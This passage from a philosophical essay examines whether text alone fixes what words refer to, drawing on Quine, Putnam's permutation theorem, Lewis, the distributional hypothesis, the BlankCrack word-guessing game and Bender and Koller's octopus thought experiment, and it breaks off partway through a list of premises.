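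"Ada watches Clem" is no exception, because it is also false on J. "Ada" refers to the fox and "Clem" to the rabbit, and the fox does watch the rabbit, but on J "watches" stands for a different set of pairs, which does not include the pair of fox and rabbit.

The same reasoning works for any number of objects. Let p(x) be the proxy of x. On J, the name of x refers to p(x), and a predicate F is true of p(x) exactly when F is true of x on I. So "x is F" has the same truth value on both interpretations, and the same goes for relations. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to, so sentences built with them keep their truth values too. "Something is hungry" also keeps its truth value, because every object is the proxy of exactly one object. "Is the same as" keeps its ordinary meaning, since two names refer to one thing on J exactly when they do on I, whereas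 the linguist who pointed at an ear and a foot had to retranslate that expression.

Three objects can be arranged in six ways, so the toy language has five rivals to interpretation I. With ten named objects, it would have 3,628,799.

### Cats, cherries and quarks

Nimtz points out that an interpretation has to preserve truth values as circumstances change, not just the current ones, because people accept "It's raining" on some days and not on others. J meets this requirement in the toy language if it reapplies its rule whenever the scene changes. If the owl eats, only the fox is hungry, so on J "is hungry" becomes true only of the fox's proxy, the owl. "Clem is hungry" is then false on both interpretations, and "Bruno is hungry" is still true on both.

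The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a general result of this kind in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He considered a language whose interpretation settles which things each predicate is true of in every possible world, meaning every complete way things might have been. If at least one predicate is true of some things but not everything in at least one world, then there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in each possible world.

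In his proof, Putnam treats each world separately. If a predicate such as "is hungry" is true of some things in a world but not others, he chooses a permutation that changes which things it is true of. Swapping one hungry thing with one that isn't is enough. He then applies the same permutation to all the other predicates in that world, as in the toy language. If a world has no predicate that is true of some things but not others, he changes nothing there.

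Putnam's best-known example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He introduced two new words, "cat*" and "mat*", whose reference depends on what the world is like. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) goes through the example case by case.

| If in some world | "cat*" is true of | "mat*" is true of | "A cat* is on a mat*" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
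| a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| no cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks | false |

"A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. In the last row it is false because quarks do not sit on one another. The actual world belongs in the first row, so if "cat" meant "cat*", people would be referring to cherries when they said "cat". "Some cats purr" would then be false unless the meaning of "purr" changed too, but the theorem guarantees that all these changes can be made together.

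Quine and Putnam drew opposite conclusions. According to Abbott and Hauser, Quine accepted that reference is indeterminate. Putnam found this unacceptable and blamed metaphysical realism, the view he was attacking, which holds that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false.

### What a corpus leaves open

Suppose speakers of the toy language write a million sentences. The text has the same words in the same order whether I or J is correct. Any statistic of the text, such as a word count, a vector or the probability of the next word, depends only on those words and their order, so it is also the same under both interpretations. A larger corpus would not help us choose between them. It would give a better estimate of how often "Bruno" comes before "is hungry", but the true frequency is compatible with both. Each further sentence is true on J if it is true on I, so adding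 sentences gives no more reason to prefer I.

Observing the circumstances in which sentences are uttered would not help either if the observer learns only which whole sentences are true in which scenes, because Putnam's theorem covers every possible scene. Quine's linguist therefore has no advantage over a text-trained model on this point.

But for a text-trained model, there are further rival interpretations that the linguist can rule out. Suppose "Ada", "Bruno" and "Clem" name the numbers 1, 2 and 3, "is hungry" means "is greater than 1", and "watches" means "is one more than". "Bruno watches Ada" then means that 2 is one more than 1, which is true, and all twelve sentences again keep their truth values. More generally, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as Lewis (1984) says in *Putnam's Paradox*. The exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that contradict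 themselves.

A linguist standing next to the fox would soon reject the arithmetical interpretation, because the speakers stop accepting "Bruno is hungry" once the fox has eaten, whereas 2 is always greater than 1. A text that recorded the change would also rule out this simple interpretation, but not a more complicated one in which the meaning of "is hungry" varies with the date. So a linguist can rule out many interpretations by observing scenes, but can never choose between I and J that way.

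### Two words or two interpretations

Proxy functions do not refute the distributional hypothesis, even though "Ada" has one distribution and two possible referents. The hypothesis and its contrapositive both compare two words under one interpretation. A counterexample would therefore have to be a pair of words in the same language that occur in all the same contexts but differ in meaning on the correct interpretation. A proxy function provides no such pair, because it only reinterprets a single word.

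Proxy functions cannot affect whether the hypothesis is true. No two objects share a proxy, so "Ada" and "Bruno" refer to different things on J exactly when they refer to different things on I. Every difference in reference therefore comes with a difference in distribution on J if and only if it does on I, and any exceptions are the same pairs of words on both.

The argument does refute the stronger claim that text alone could identify the function f that maps a word's distribution d(w) to its meaning. For the names in the toy language, if f gives the right referents on I, then p(f(d(w))) gives the right referents on J, and both functions fit the text perfectly. Distribution may therefore determine meaning once an interpretation is fixed, but it does not determine the interpretation. This result is consistent with Sahlgren's reading of Harris, on which distributions show how words differ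 but not what they name.

Proxy functions also preserve inferential meaning. "Bruno watches Ada" implies "Something watches Ada" on both interpretations, and every other inference that depends on logical form also holds on both. Because the argument concerns referential meaning, anyone who thinks that a word's meaning consists entirely in such inferential relations to other words can accept Putnam's theorem without concluding that text leaves any meaning out.

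### Causes and "more theory"

Most people would say that "Ada" refers to the rabbit because the rabbit, not the fox, leads people to say "Ada". Putnam answered in 1980 that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory" (quoted by Abbott and Hauser). Suppose the speakers add a sentence to their language: "'Ada' refers to the animal that causes people to say 'Ada'." "Refers to" and "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other expressions. On J, "causes" relates the fox to people's saying "Ada", because the fox is the rabbit's proxy, and "refers to" relates "Ada" to the fox, so the new sentence is true on J as well.

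Lewis replied that this misunderstands what a constraint is. A correct interpretation must conform to the constraint, rather than make a sentence about the constraint true. If the rabbit in fact causes people to say "Ada", then J violates the causal constraint, whatever J assigns to the word "causes". Lewis also explained why Putnam's answer can seem unbeatable. A sceptic can demand to know what the words of any reply refer to, and can repeat the demand for every later reply, so the respondent can never win the exchange, even if they were right from the start.

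Lewis's distinction seems correct, and it has a consequence for machines that he did not discuss. Even if a corpus contained everything ever written about causal theories of reference, all of it would be more theory for a model that learns from the corpus, and J could reinterpret it along with the rest. Whether the model's own words satisfy the causal constraint depends on what causes the model to produce them, which is a fact about the model and its surroundings that no statistic of the corpus can settle.

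Nimtz argues that even Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson, who also defended the indeterminacy of reference, should accept a constraint of this kind. Both held that only people's use of language determines what their words mean, and that this use includes how things around speakers prompt them to respond. Some utterances depend on one part of a scene. An interpretation that assigns "rabbit" to something on the far side of the moon doesn't fit this, and Nimtz concludes that only rather exceptional proxy functions are compatible with how people use words. The rabbit's parts and stages are still a problem, since they are in the same part of the scene as the rabbit.

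### Natural candidates

Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, Lewis looked for the constraint in the candidates for reference rather than in causes. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, but a few reflect real similarities and differences in nature. He held that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates.

For Lewis, naturalness comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things is less natural still. Philosophers invented "grue" to describe things that are, roughly, green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. The correct interpretation best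 balances the naturalness of the referents against making speakers' beliefs true. This balance explains why people could talk about cats and stars before they had words for the properties of quarks.

The proposal handles Putnam's example well. Cats are a fairly natural class, while defining "cat*" takes three clauses that mention cats, mats, cherries and trees. Similarly, "is hungry" on J means "is the proxy of something hungry", and spelling that out requires a list of which animal is the proxy of which.

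The arithmetical interpretation is harder for Lewis to rule out, because "is greater than 1" and "is one more than" are short and not arbitrary. Three objects are too few for a fair test, and a richer text would probably need much clumsier arithmetic. Still, *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams, 2005) treats an arithmetical interpretation as a serious problem for accounts like Lewis's.

Lewis's constraint excludes the cherries but may not help with the linguist's original problem. He admitted in a footnote that rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts and the scattered whole made up of all rabbits "seem only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves".

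Some philosophers also object to the idea that some classes are more natural than others. Putnam called it "spooky". Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls it "anti-nominalism" because it treats classes as real and as either natural or arbitrary. But Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, reports that many philosophers now accept the idea for predicates and disagree about whether it extends to logical words like "some".

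Lewis's constraint depends only on the candidates for reference, not on how speakers are connected to them. If Lewis was right and the constraint makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits when a person uses the word, it should do the same for a machine that produces the same sentences, provided that the machine's words mean anything at all. Someone who uses the constraint to defend human reference therefore cannot use proxy functions to deny reference to the machine without adding a condition on speakers.

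### Accepting the result

Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable and thought this harmless. He had replaced Quine's translator with an interpreter whose task, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to construct a theory that yields the meaning of each of the speaker's sentences. To do that, the theory has to state correctly when each sentence is true. Assigning objects to words is only a means to that end, and if several assignments work, any of them will do. Davidson compared them to temperature scales. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius and a reading of 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

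Nimtz finds the consequences much more serious. If reference is indeterminate, a speaker who says that Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever is no more talking about Gene Kelly than about Mount Everest or Khrushchev's shoe. Since people can think what they say, their thoughts have no determinate objects either.

The comparison with temperature explains why people can converse successfully, because two people who agree about when every sentence would be true will never disagree in practice about what the words in it refer to. The comparison does not remove the impression that "Gene Kelly" refers to a dancer and not to a mountain. But anyone who agrees with Davidson should ask whether a machine can learn from text when sentences are true, rather than whether its words have determinate referents. The answer is not obvious, because the arithmetical interpretation fits the twelve sentences but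 misrepresents what would make them false.

### From sentences to words

Werning (2004), in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, tried to recover the meanings of words from the meanings of sentences. Quine had allowed that observation sentences like "Gavagai" have determinate stimulus meanings, the stimulations that would prompt assent or dissent. Werning added three principles that he thought Quine could accept:

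- Compositionality: the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.
- The context principle: two expressions have the same meaning exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression.
- The category principle: expressions with the same meaning belong to the same grammatical category.

The logician Wilfrid Hodges had proved that, given these principles, the meanings of a suitable set of sentences extend to all the parts of those sentences in exactly one way, "up to isomorphism". Werning concluded that the words in observation sentences have determinate meanings after all.

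"Up to isomorphism" means that two assignments of meaning count as the same if they agree about which expressions are synonymous. *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* (Kupffer, 2008) illustrates this with a language that has two names, a and b, and two predicates, P and Q. The meanings of its four sentences are pieces of fruit. Pa and Pb mean the apple, and Qa and Qb mean the pear. Swapping a and b never changes a sentence's meaning, so the two names are synonymous. Swapping P and Q does change it, so the two predicates are not. But this does not show what a or P means. One could assign them other pieces of fruit, or even lice, as long as a and b received the same meaning and P and Q received different ones. Kupffer concludes that the theorem fixes the structure of the meanings but not their content.

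In the toy language, I and J agree about which expressions have the same reference, so we cannot use Hodges' theorem to choose between them. Werning explicitly did not dispute the inscrutability of reference, and he concluded that the meanings he recovered do not determine reference. His result is close to the best the distributional hypothesis offers, a complete account of which words are alike in meaning and which differ, but not of what any of them stands for.

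Kupffer argues that Werning does not fully achieve even this. Suppose one adds a predicate R to the fruit language, so that Ra means the apple and Rb the pear. Then a and b are no longer synonymous. Likewise, words that are interchangeable in all observation sentences may not be interchangeable in other kinds of sentences, so the observation sentences do not settle which words are synonymous in the language as a whole. Kupffer therefore thinks that Werning's own methods support Quine. Speakers accept both "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "Bachelors are bachelors" whatever they are shown, and the observation sentences do not determine whether the two mean the same.

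### The same argument about people

Someone might accept this for machines but exempt people, because people know what they are thinking of when they write. Reynolds (1994) illustrates the issue in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* by making Mount Everest the proxy of London, the moon the proxy of Everest, and London the proxy of the moon, while everything else is its own proxy. "London is foggy" then amounts to "Everest is the proxy of something foggy", which is true exactly when London is foggy. But if Reynolds became convinced that Everest had never existed, he would still accept that London is foggy but no longer accept the sentence about Everest.

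So a community whose members had Everest in mind when they wrote "London" could write a different text from ours if a hoax persuaded them that there was no such mountain. To keep the two interpretations equally good, a defender of the argument has to reinterpret people's thoughts in the same way as their words. Reynolds objects that those who hold the ordinary view of reference have no reason to accept this. But if they do accept it, people are no longer exempt from the argument.

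Anyone who uses proxy functions to argue that machines don't refer therefore faces a dilemma. If nothing settles what words refer to, then people fail to refer to rabbits just as language models do. If something does settle what people's words refer to, then any difference between people and machines depends on whether machines have that thing too. Putnam's theorem can't show whether they do, because it applies to any speaker whose sentences are true in the same circumstances.

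The theorem rules out the possibility that the missing thing is a fact about which sentences are true, or would be true in other circumstances, since I and J agree on all of that. Natural candidates for reference would be available to both people and machines. A causal connection to rabbits might distinguish people from machines, but then a critic has to show that a model lacks the right kind of connection even though people who had seen rabbits wrote its training text.

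## Words that share almost all their contexts

Harris's examples are a starting point in the search for words that differ in meaning but not in distribution. In a 1954 passage that Lenci and Sahlgren quote, he called "oculist" and "eye-doctor" synonyms because they have almost identical environments. He held that "oculist" and "lawyer", which share only some of their environments, differ in meaning by an amount that roughly matches the difference in their environments.

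The table gives invented counts of how often each word fills the blank in four sentences.

| | "The ___ tested my eyesight" | "The ___ prescribed glasses" | "The ___ questioned the witness" | "The ___ sent a bill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| eye-doctor | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| lawyer | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The dot product for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" is 8×7 + 6×7 + 0×0 + 4×4 = 114. The lengths of the vectors are √116 and √114, so the cosine is 114/√(116×114), or about 0.99. "Oculist" and "lawyer" overlap only in the sentence about the bill. Their dot product is 4×5 = 20, the lengths are √116 and √106, and the cosine is about 0.18.

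The cosine is 0.99 rather than 1, probably by chance, since the gap comes from one eyesight test and one pair of glasses. But the calculation doesn't distinguish chance from a slight difference in meaning.

Harris also made an exception for sentences that contain both words. "An oculist is an eye-doctor" is informative, but nobody has a reason to write "An oculist is an oculist". Sentences about the words themselves are also a problem, because "'Oculist' has seven letters" becomes false if "eye-doctor" replaces "oculist". If such sentences count, no two words have exactly the same distribution, not even perfect synonyms. The claim that words with the same distribution have the same meaning would then be true only because no pair of words could test it. To make the claim testable, one has to exclude these sentences or tolerate small differences in distribution, and then decide which differences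 are small enough.

### Hearts and kidneys

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, examined a similar test, which counts two expressions as synonymous if swapping one for the other never changes whether a sentence is true. He found the same problem with quotation, and suggested treating a quoted word as part of a single longer word, so that the test would not apply inside it. He then asked whether expressions with different meanings could still pass the test.

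Quine's example was "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which he said were perhaps true of exactly the same animals. Insects are an exception, since they have a simple heart and no true kidneys, but any two descriptions that happen to fit the same things would make the same point. In a language whose only logical resources are words like "not", "and", "all" and "some", the truth of a sentence depends only on which things each predicate is true of. If the two expressions fit the same animals, "All creatures with a heart need oxygen" stays true when "kidney" replaces "heart", and so does every other true sentence in that language. The expressions then pass the test, yet having a heart is not the same as having a kidney.

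The result changes if the language also contains "necessarily". "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true. Replacing the second "heart" with "kidney" makes it false, since an animal could have had a heart without a kidney. Swapping "bachelor" and "unmarried man" in the same kind of sentence doesn't make it false, because necessarily all and only bachelors are unmarried men.

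Quine thought this solution was nearly circular. For the test to work, "necessarily" has to apply only to analytic statements, which are true by virtue of their meanings alone. So anyone who understands the word must already know whether "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic or merely true. But knowing that is the same as knowing whether "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonymous, and Quine had hoped to use synonymy to explain what makes a statement analytic.

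His test concerns truth, while the distributional hypothesis concerns what people write, and the two can give different results. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can be swapped without making a true sentence false, but writers presumably mention hearts when they discuss blood pressure and kidneys when they discuss urine. "Friday" and "Saturday" have very similar distributions, but swapping them in "The bank closed early last Friday" can make a true sentence false.

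Quine's pair is therefore not a counterexample to Harris. If the meaning of an expression is just the set of things it is true of, the two expressions have the same meaning but different distributions. That is a problem only for the view that synonyms must share their contexts. If meaning is more than that set, the expressions differ in both meaning and distribution, as Harris would expect.

The circularity is less of a problem for a text-trained model than for a philosopher who wants a definition, because the model does not have to define "necessarily". It can pick up the difference from sentences such as "The animal's heart was sound but its kidneys had failed". But people use "must" for laws of nature as well as for definitions. They write that a bachelor must be unmarried and also that an animal with a heart must have some way to clean its blood. A model could thus learn that two expressions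 differ without learning whether the difference is due to meaning or to fact. Quine would not have counted this as a failure, since he doubted that anyone had drawn a boundary between the two.

### Friday and Saturday

Ordinary text contains many closer pairs. In slides for a July 2022 talk, Paperno listed the days of the week, the ordinals from "first" to "tenth", and "Manchester" and "Liverpool". Paperno also mentioned "north" and "south", which inference systems need to distinguish. Such words can fill the same slot in a sentence, a relation that linguists call paradigmatic. Lenci and Sahlgren illustrate it with "green", "blue" and "red", each of which can come before a word like "paint".

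Paperno's slides contrast an easy blank with a hard one. In "She was in the ___", any reasonable model gives "office" a higher probability than "Saturday". In "She was in the office last ___", both "Friday" and "Saturday" make sense, and the only clue is that fewer people work at weekends.

Automatic scoring can miss such differences too. Paperno, Mickus and Constant worked on generating dictionary definitions from word vectors. For "Wednesday", the reference definition was "the fourth day of the week". According to Paperno, standard scoring would rate the generated answer "the tenth day of the week" higher than Wiktionary's accurate but longer entry, presumably because the generated answer differs from the reference by only one word.

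In 2018, Paperno, Alicia Krebs and Alessandro Lenci ran a contest on differences between related words. Given "apple", "banana" and "red", a system had to decide whether being red distinguishes an apple from a banana. The organisers checked about 5,000 triples by hand. The best system got 75% right, a method based on cosines got 61%, and Paperno put the upper bound at 90%. The gap between 61% and 75% suggests that the vectors or other data available to the systems contained information that the cosine method did not capture.

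In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) imagined a training text of only two sentences, both about a team that struggles through three quarters of a game. By the end, the team has won in one sentence and lost in the other. All the other words are the same, so "won" and "lost" have exactly the same distribution and would appear to mean much the same thing.

Within that tiny text, the example refutes the claim that words with the same distribution have the same meaning. But one more sentence, such as "They lifted the trophy because they had won", is enough to make the distributions differ. Roitblat accepted that a larger text contains more relations to learn from, but maintained that a model trained on it would still follow the same kind of pattern. The hypothesis is therefore plausible only for distributions across a whole language, or at least a very large sample of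 it.

### A guessing game

Mickus and colleagues built an online game called BlankCrack to find out whether any real pairs of words are impossible to tell apart. It shows a player up to five sentences with the same word missing from each, and the player chooses between the missing word and another word, the foil. Neither the foil nor any word with the same stem as the foil appears in the sentences. Random guessing gives 50% correct answers.

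The game ran in English, French, Italian, Spanish and Russian, with 4 million sentences per language from Wikipedia, books, parliamentary debates and film subtitles. The researchers chose some word pairs by hand, including months, days, numbers and colours. To find others, they trained a word2vec model on each language's sentences, sampled a million pairs at random and kept the 250 with the highest cosine similarities. Players could also propose pairs, and they scored higher the more often other players failed on them.

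Players gave just over 7,000 answers in about a month, and 80% were correct. If players guessed with even odds whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 40%. They were right at least 80% of the time on 804 of 1,656 pairs, slightly under half.

The hard pairs included "hyena" and "jackal" in English, "cilantro" and "cebollino" (coriander and chives) in Spanish, and "chenapan" and "polisson" in French. For each pair, players found the missing word in only two of six attempts. The French words both mean something like "rascal", so players may have confused them only because they are near-synonyms, as the hypothesis predicts.

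Six attempts are also very few. If every pair had six answers and players had an 80% chance of getting each one right, the probability of two or fewer correct answers for a given pair would be about 1.7%, so about 28 of the 1,656 pairs would score that low by chance. Mickus and colleagues warned that the average pair had only 4.6 answers and that the success rates were often not statistically reliable.

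Mickus later presented a larger set of 14,493 answers in *On the Status of Word Embeddings as Implementations of the Distributional Hypothesis*. About 88% of them came from rounds with five sentences. He compared the players with word2vec, BERT (a 2019 language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides) and two crude strategies explained in *Of Squids and Squirrels* (Mickus, 2022). One strategy always picks the more frequent of the two words. The other picks the word that more often follows the word just before the blank, so after "an" it picks "elephant" over "potato".

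People made fewer mistakes than word2vec and BERT, which made fewer than the crude strategies. Mickus also checked whether people and models found the same examples difficult. The correlations were positive but well below the slightly over 40% that he would expect between two groups of people. By this measure, word2vec and BERT were not clearly better than the crude strategies. So even when these models chose the right word, they may have done so differently from people.

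Paperno concluded from the game that semantics is more than 80% distributional and that the rest needs "reference and knowledge". The figure is hard to justify because it measures how often players chose correctly between two words, not how much of meaning is distributional. The players also already knew both words, and someone who has seen a nature film about hyenas can use that knowledge to choose. A correct answer therefore does not show that anyone could learn what "hyena" means from the sentences. Failures are more informative, because if people who know both animals cannot tell which one a text is about, a model with only that text is unlikely to do better.

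Paperno suggested distinguishing the hyena from the jackal by the database categories "Carnivorans of Africa" and "Carnivorans of Asia", but a model could learn the same facts from sentences about where the animals live. His work on photo captions is a better example of information from outside text. It used vectors built from each place's distance, direction, size and type. An ordinary captioning system described one canal scene as "just west of horton village", whereas the system with these vectors correctly put it near Hatton. A model could not learn where a particular photographer was standing from how people use the name "Hatton".

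### Rare contexts

Players of BlankCrack can fail to tell two words apart even when the words have clearly different distributions. "The Day of the ___" strongly suggests "jackal" to anyone who knows the thriller, and a mention of laughter favours "hyena", but most sentences about either animal contain no such clue.

Suppose one sentence in 200 contains a clue that reveals the answer. The chance that five random sentences include at least one clue is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. A player who guesses the rest of the time would be right in about 51% of rounds, barely better than chance. With 1,000 sentences, the chance of at least one clue is over 99%. So scores near 50% in the game show only that the words share their frequent contexts, and they may still differ in rare ones.

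A measure of overall similarity can hide this difference even when the whole corpus is available. Suppose "hyena" and "jackal" each occur 1,000 times, 995 times in contexts they share and 5 times with clues of their own. If, for simplicity, the shared contexts form one component of the vector and each word's own clues form a separate component, the vectors are (995, 5, 0) and (995, 0, 5), and their cosine is about 0.99997. The vectors still record which clues belong to which animal, but those clues have almost no effect on the cosine. A program that compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers may lose them.

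Unlike word2vec, which has one fixed vector per word, a model that processes whole passages can give a rare clue much more weight when it appears. Grindrod and colleagues describe the mechanism, called self-attention. The model starts with a vector for each word and transforms these vectors in ways learned during training. It then uses dot products between the transformed vectors to score how much each word in the passage should contribute to the new vector at a given position. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the weighted sum of the word vectors after another transformation. The model repeats this process over many layers.

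Predicting the missing word in "Yesterday was Friday, so today is ___" requires information from "Friday" and "yesterday". If their scores are 3 and 1, and the only other word considered, "so", scores 0, then the weights are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, or about 0.84 for "Friday", 0.11 for "yesterday" and 0.04 for "so". "Friday" then dominates the new vector, even if it would matter little in an average over all sentences about Saturdays. Grindrod argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the way these models work contains a new theory of how context and meaning are related.

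Training also rewards the model for using the clue. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model predicts a day but doesn't distinguish among the seven, it gives each a probability of 1/7, and the penalty is about 1.95. If it gives the correct day, "Saturday", a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01. By contrast, in "See you on ___" no model can do better than match how often people name each day. Most of the possible reduction in penalty from distinguishing the days therefore comes from the minority of passages in which the context helps identify the day.

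Reading the whole sentence is not enough by itself, since BERT does so and still did worse than people in the game. Roitblat gives a later example of a model following a familiar pattern instead of a rare one. He asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it answered that they weigh the same. He then searched the web and found 4,750 results for the version comparing a pound of each, and one for his own version, posted after the model's training.

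Roitblat took the mistake as clear evidence that such models do not reason. ChatGPT's answer also included the correct conversion, about 2.2 pounds to a kilogram. The model had learned how the two units differ but failed to apply it, so the error does not show that text lacks the information. It also does not show a limit of current models. Paperno's examples used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, as does BERT, and today's chatbots routinely handle dates, units and directions.

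### "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part"

The English expressions "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are easy to tell apart from text. People write that they have two rabbits in a hutch, but they don't write how many undetached rabbit parts it contains, since the number depends on how one divides up a rabbit. A rabbit may weigh two kilograms, while its ear weighs much less. "Undetached rabbit part" also occurs almost exclusively in philosophy, near "Quine" or "gavagai", so even a simple count of neighbouring words would separate it from "rabbit".

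Quine's linguist has more trouble when asking about one word at a time. Suppose the unknown language has the word "gavagai" for a rabbit and "gavapart" for an undetached rabbit part. A speaker asked either word as a question says yes whenever a rabbit is in view and no otherwise. The two one-word sentences therefore have the same stimulus meaning, although the words differ in meaning. So the principle that the same evidence implies the same meaning is false when the evidence consists of scenes.

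The textual principle still holds in this example, because the two words are used differently in longer sentences. With one rabbit in view, the speaker accepts "There is exactly one gavagai" and rejects "There is exactly one gavapart". Someone could notice this difference from transcripts of such conversations alone, without ever seeing a rabbit. The linguist can notice it too, by asking the speaker about longer sentences.

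But noticing that the words differ does not settle which of them refers to rabbits, since a translator could still reinterpret the whole language. It would also be a mistake to argue as follows:

1. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with the same contexts have the same meaning.
2. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" have the same contexts.
3. They differ in meaning.
4. Therefore, the distributional hypothesis is false.

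Premise 1 is about textual contexts. Premise 2 is false of textual contexts and sounds true only if "context" means the scene in which someone speaks. The argument also fails if both premises are about scenes, because the distributional hypothesis makes no claim about scenes.

### From the text to the scene

The ambiguity is easy to fall into because researchers use "context" for both things. In a study of verbs, White, Hacquard and colleagues use "linguistic contexts" for the words and sentence structures around a verb and "nonlinguistic contexts" for situations such as meals and play. They found that verbs in speech to and around children had more complex distributions at meals than at play. In a large experiment in which people had to guess words, the complexity of a verb's distribution was not directly related to how much information the distribution carried about the verb's meaning.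 The situation in which a verb was spoken affected how much the surrounding words revealed.

The double use goes back at least to Firth, whose notion of context was broader than Harris's. In *Distribution is not enough*, Lücking, Cooper and colleagues quote Firth on relations between parts of a text and the objects, persons or events in the situation. They object that computational linguists appeal to the idea that meaning is use but count only occurrences in text.

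Lücking and colleagues' philosophical case against the distributional hypothesis includes an argument similar to Quine's, published by the philosopher Saul Kripke in 1982. "Quus" is an invented arithmetical operation that gives the same results as "plus" up to some point and different results after it. If all the sums anyone has observed lie below that point, "+" could stand for either operation, just as "gavagai" could stand for rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But a single sum beyond that point would rule out this version of "quus", leaving only versions that diverge later, whereas no additional scene would rule out undetached rabbit parts. Lücking and colleagues endorse Kripke's argument only with reservations. They think it works against theories on which a word has a fixed set of referents, and they reject such theories.

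They rely more on an argument by the British philosopher Colin McGinn. People sometimes use words incorrectly, for example by calling a hare a rabbit, and a record of use includes these mistakes. McGinn argued that the notion of use alone is not enough to tell correct uses from incorrect ones. Corrections in a corpus, such as "That's a hare, not a rabbit", are also uses, and some are mistaken. A child faces the same difficulty, since children also learn from other people's uses and corrections, so the argument does not by itself distinguish people from machines.

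"I" refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes, and Lücking and colleagues argue that the surrounding words in a sentence give no clue to this. A child has to notice who is speaking to whom. The researchers describe a game in which a child, her mother and her father talk about which of them is dirty. The three can take the roles of speaker, addressee and bystander in six ways, and any one of them can be dirty, which makes 18 equally likely situations. One player says "I", "you" or "she", another responds, and the parents' reactions show whether the response was right. Choices that succeed become more likely in later rounds. The researchers did not simulate the game, but they cite earlier results showing that players of such games settle on a shared vocabulary.

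This is a good account of how a child could learn pronouns, but it doesn't show that text is useless for learning them. "I" occurs with "am" and "you" with "are", so their distributions differ. Novels are also full of lines like "'I'm dirty,' said the girl", which identify the speaker and so show that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Neither people nor machines can tell who "I" refers to in a transcript that omits the speakers' names.

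In another of their examples, one person mentions finding an earring the day before and the other asks, "Where?" The question is about a place nobody has mentioned. The people talking may be able to look at the spot, but a reader has to wait for an answer such as "Under the sofa", which may never come.

Lücking and colleagues conclude that distributional methods succeed only after the fact, because people must already know what words refer to before they can produce the text that a program analyses. They are probably right about how the text is produced, but it does not follow that a learner needs the same knowledge in advance. Geologists can work out where a river once ran from the gravel it left, without having seen the river. A learner could similarly recover meaning from text if the text preserves enough traces of what its writers were talking about, which has to be settled separately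 for each kind of meaning.

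## An octopus that reads messages but never sees the islands

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), denied that a learner could recover meaning from text in this way. They argued that a system trained only on form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, has no way to learn what the language means. Researchers were already arguing about whether language models understand anything, and an oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the dispute as coming to a head with this paper and its octopus thought experiment.

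### The cable, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs behind, so A and B can send each other messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot visit or see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict accurately how B will respond to each of A's messages. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts, and perhaps guesses that they are partly interchangeable.

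Eventually the octopus grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller thought it might pass for B in small talk, because a reply to a remark about daily life only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" in response to similar messages, so the octopus sends that. A may well accept it. According to Bender and Koller, this is only because A supplies the reply's meaning. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes that this correspondent does too.

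Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A means and would fail the test here, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception. Bender and Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the same emergency as a prompt, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

### The argument in premises

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. For example, "It's Monday" might be paired with the wish to decline a late party. On their definition, understanding an expression means recovering the intent i from e.

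A listener works out what a speaker intends by combining the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across all its uses, with what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to infer that this is a pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that text alone is not enough to learn standing meanings either, because these also connect language to something outside it, for instance by allowing people to test whether a sentence is true.

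Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To understand an expression is to work out the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as coconuts, bank accounts or imaginary worlds.
3. A system trained only on form receives expressions, but no independent evidence of the intents behind them or the things they are about.
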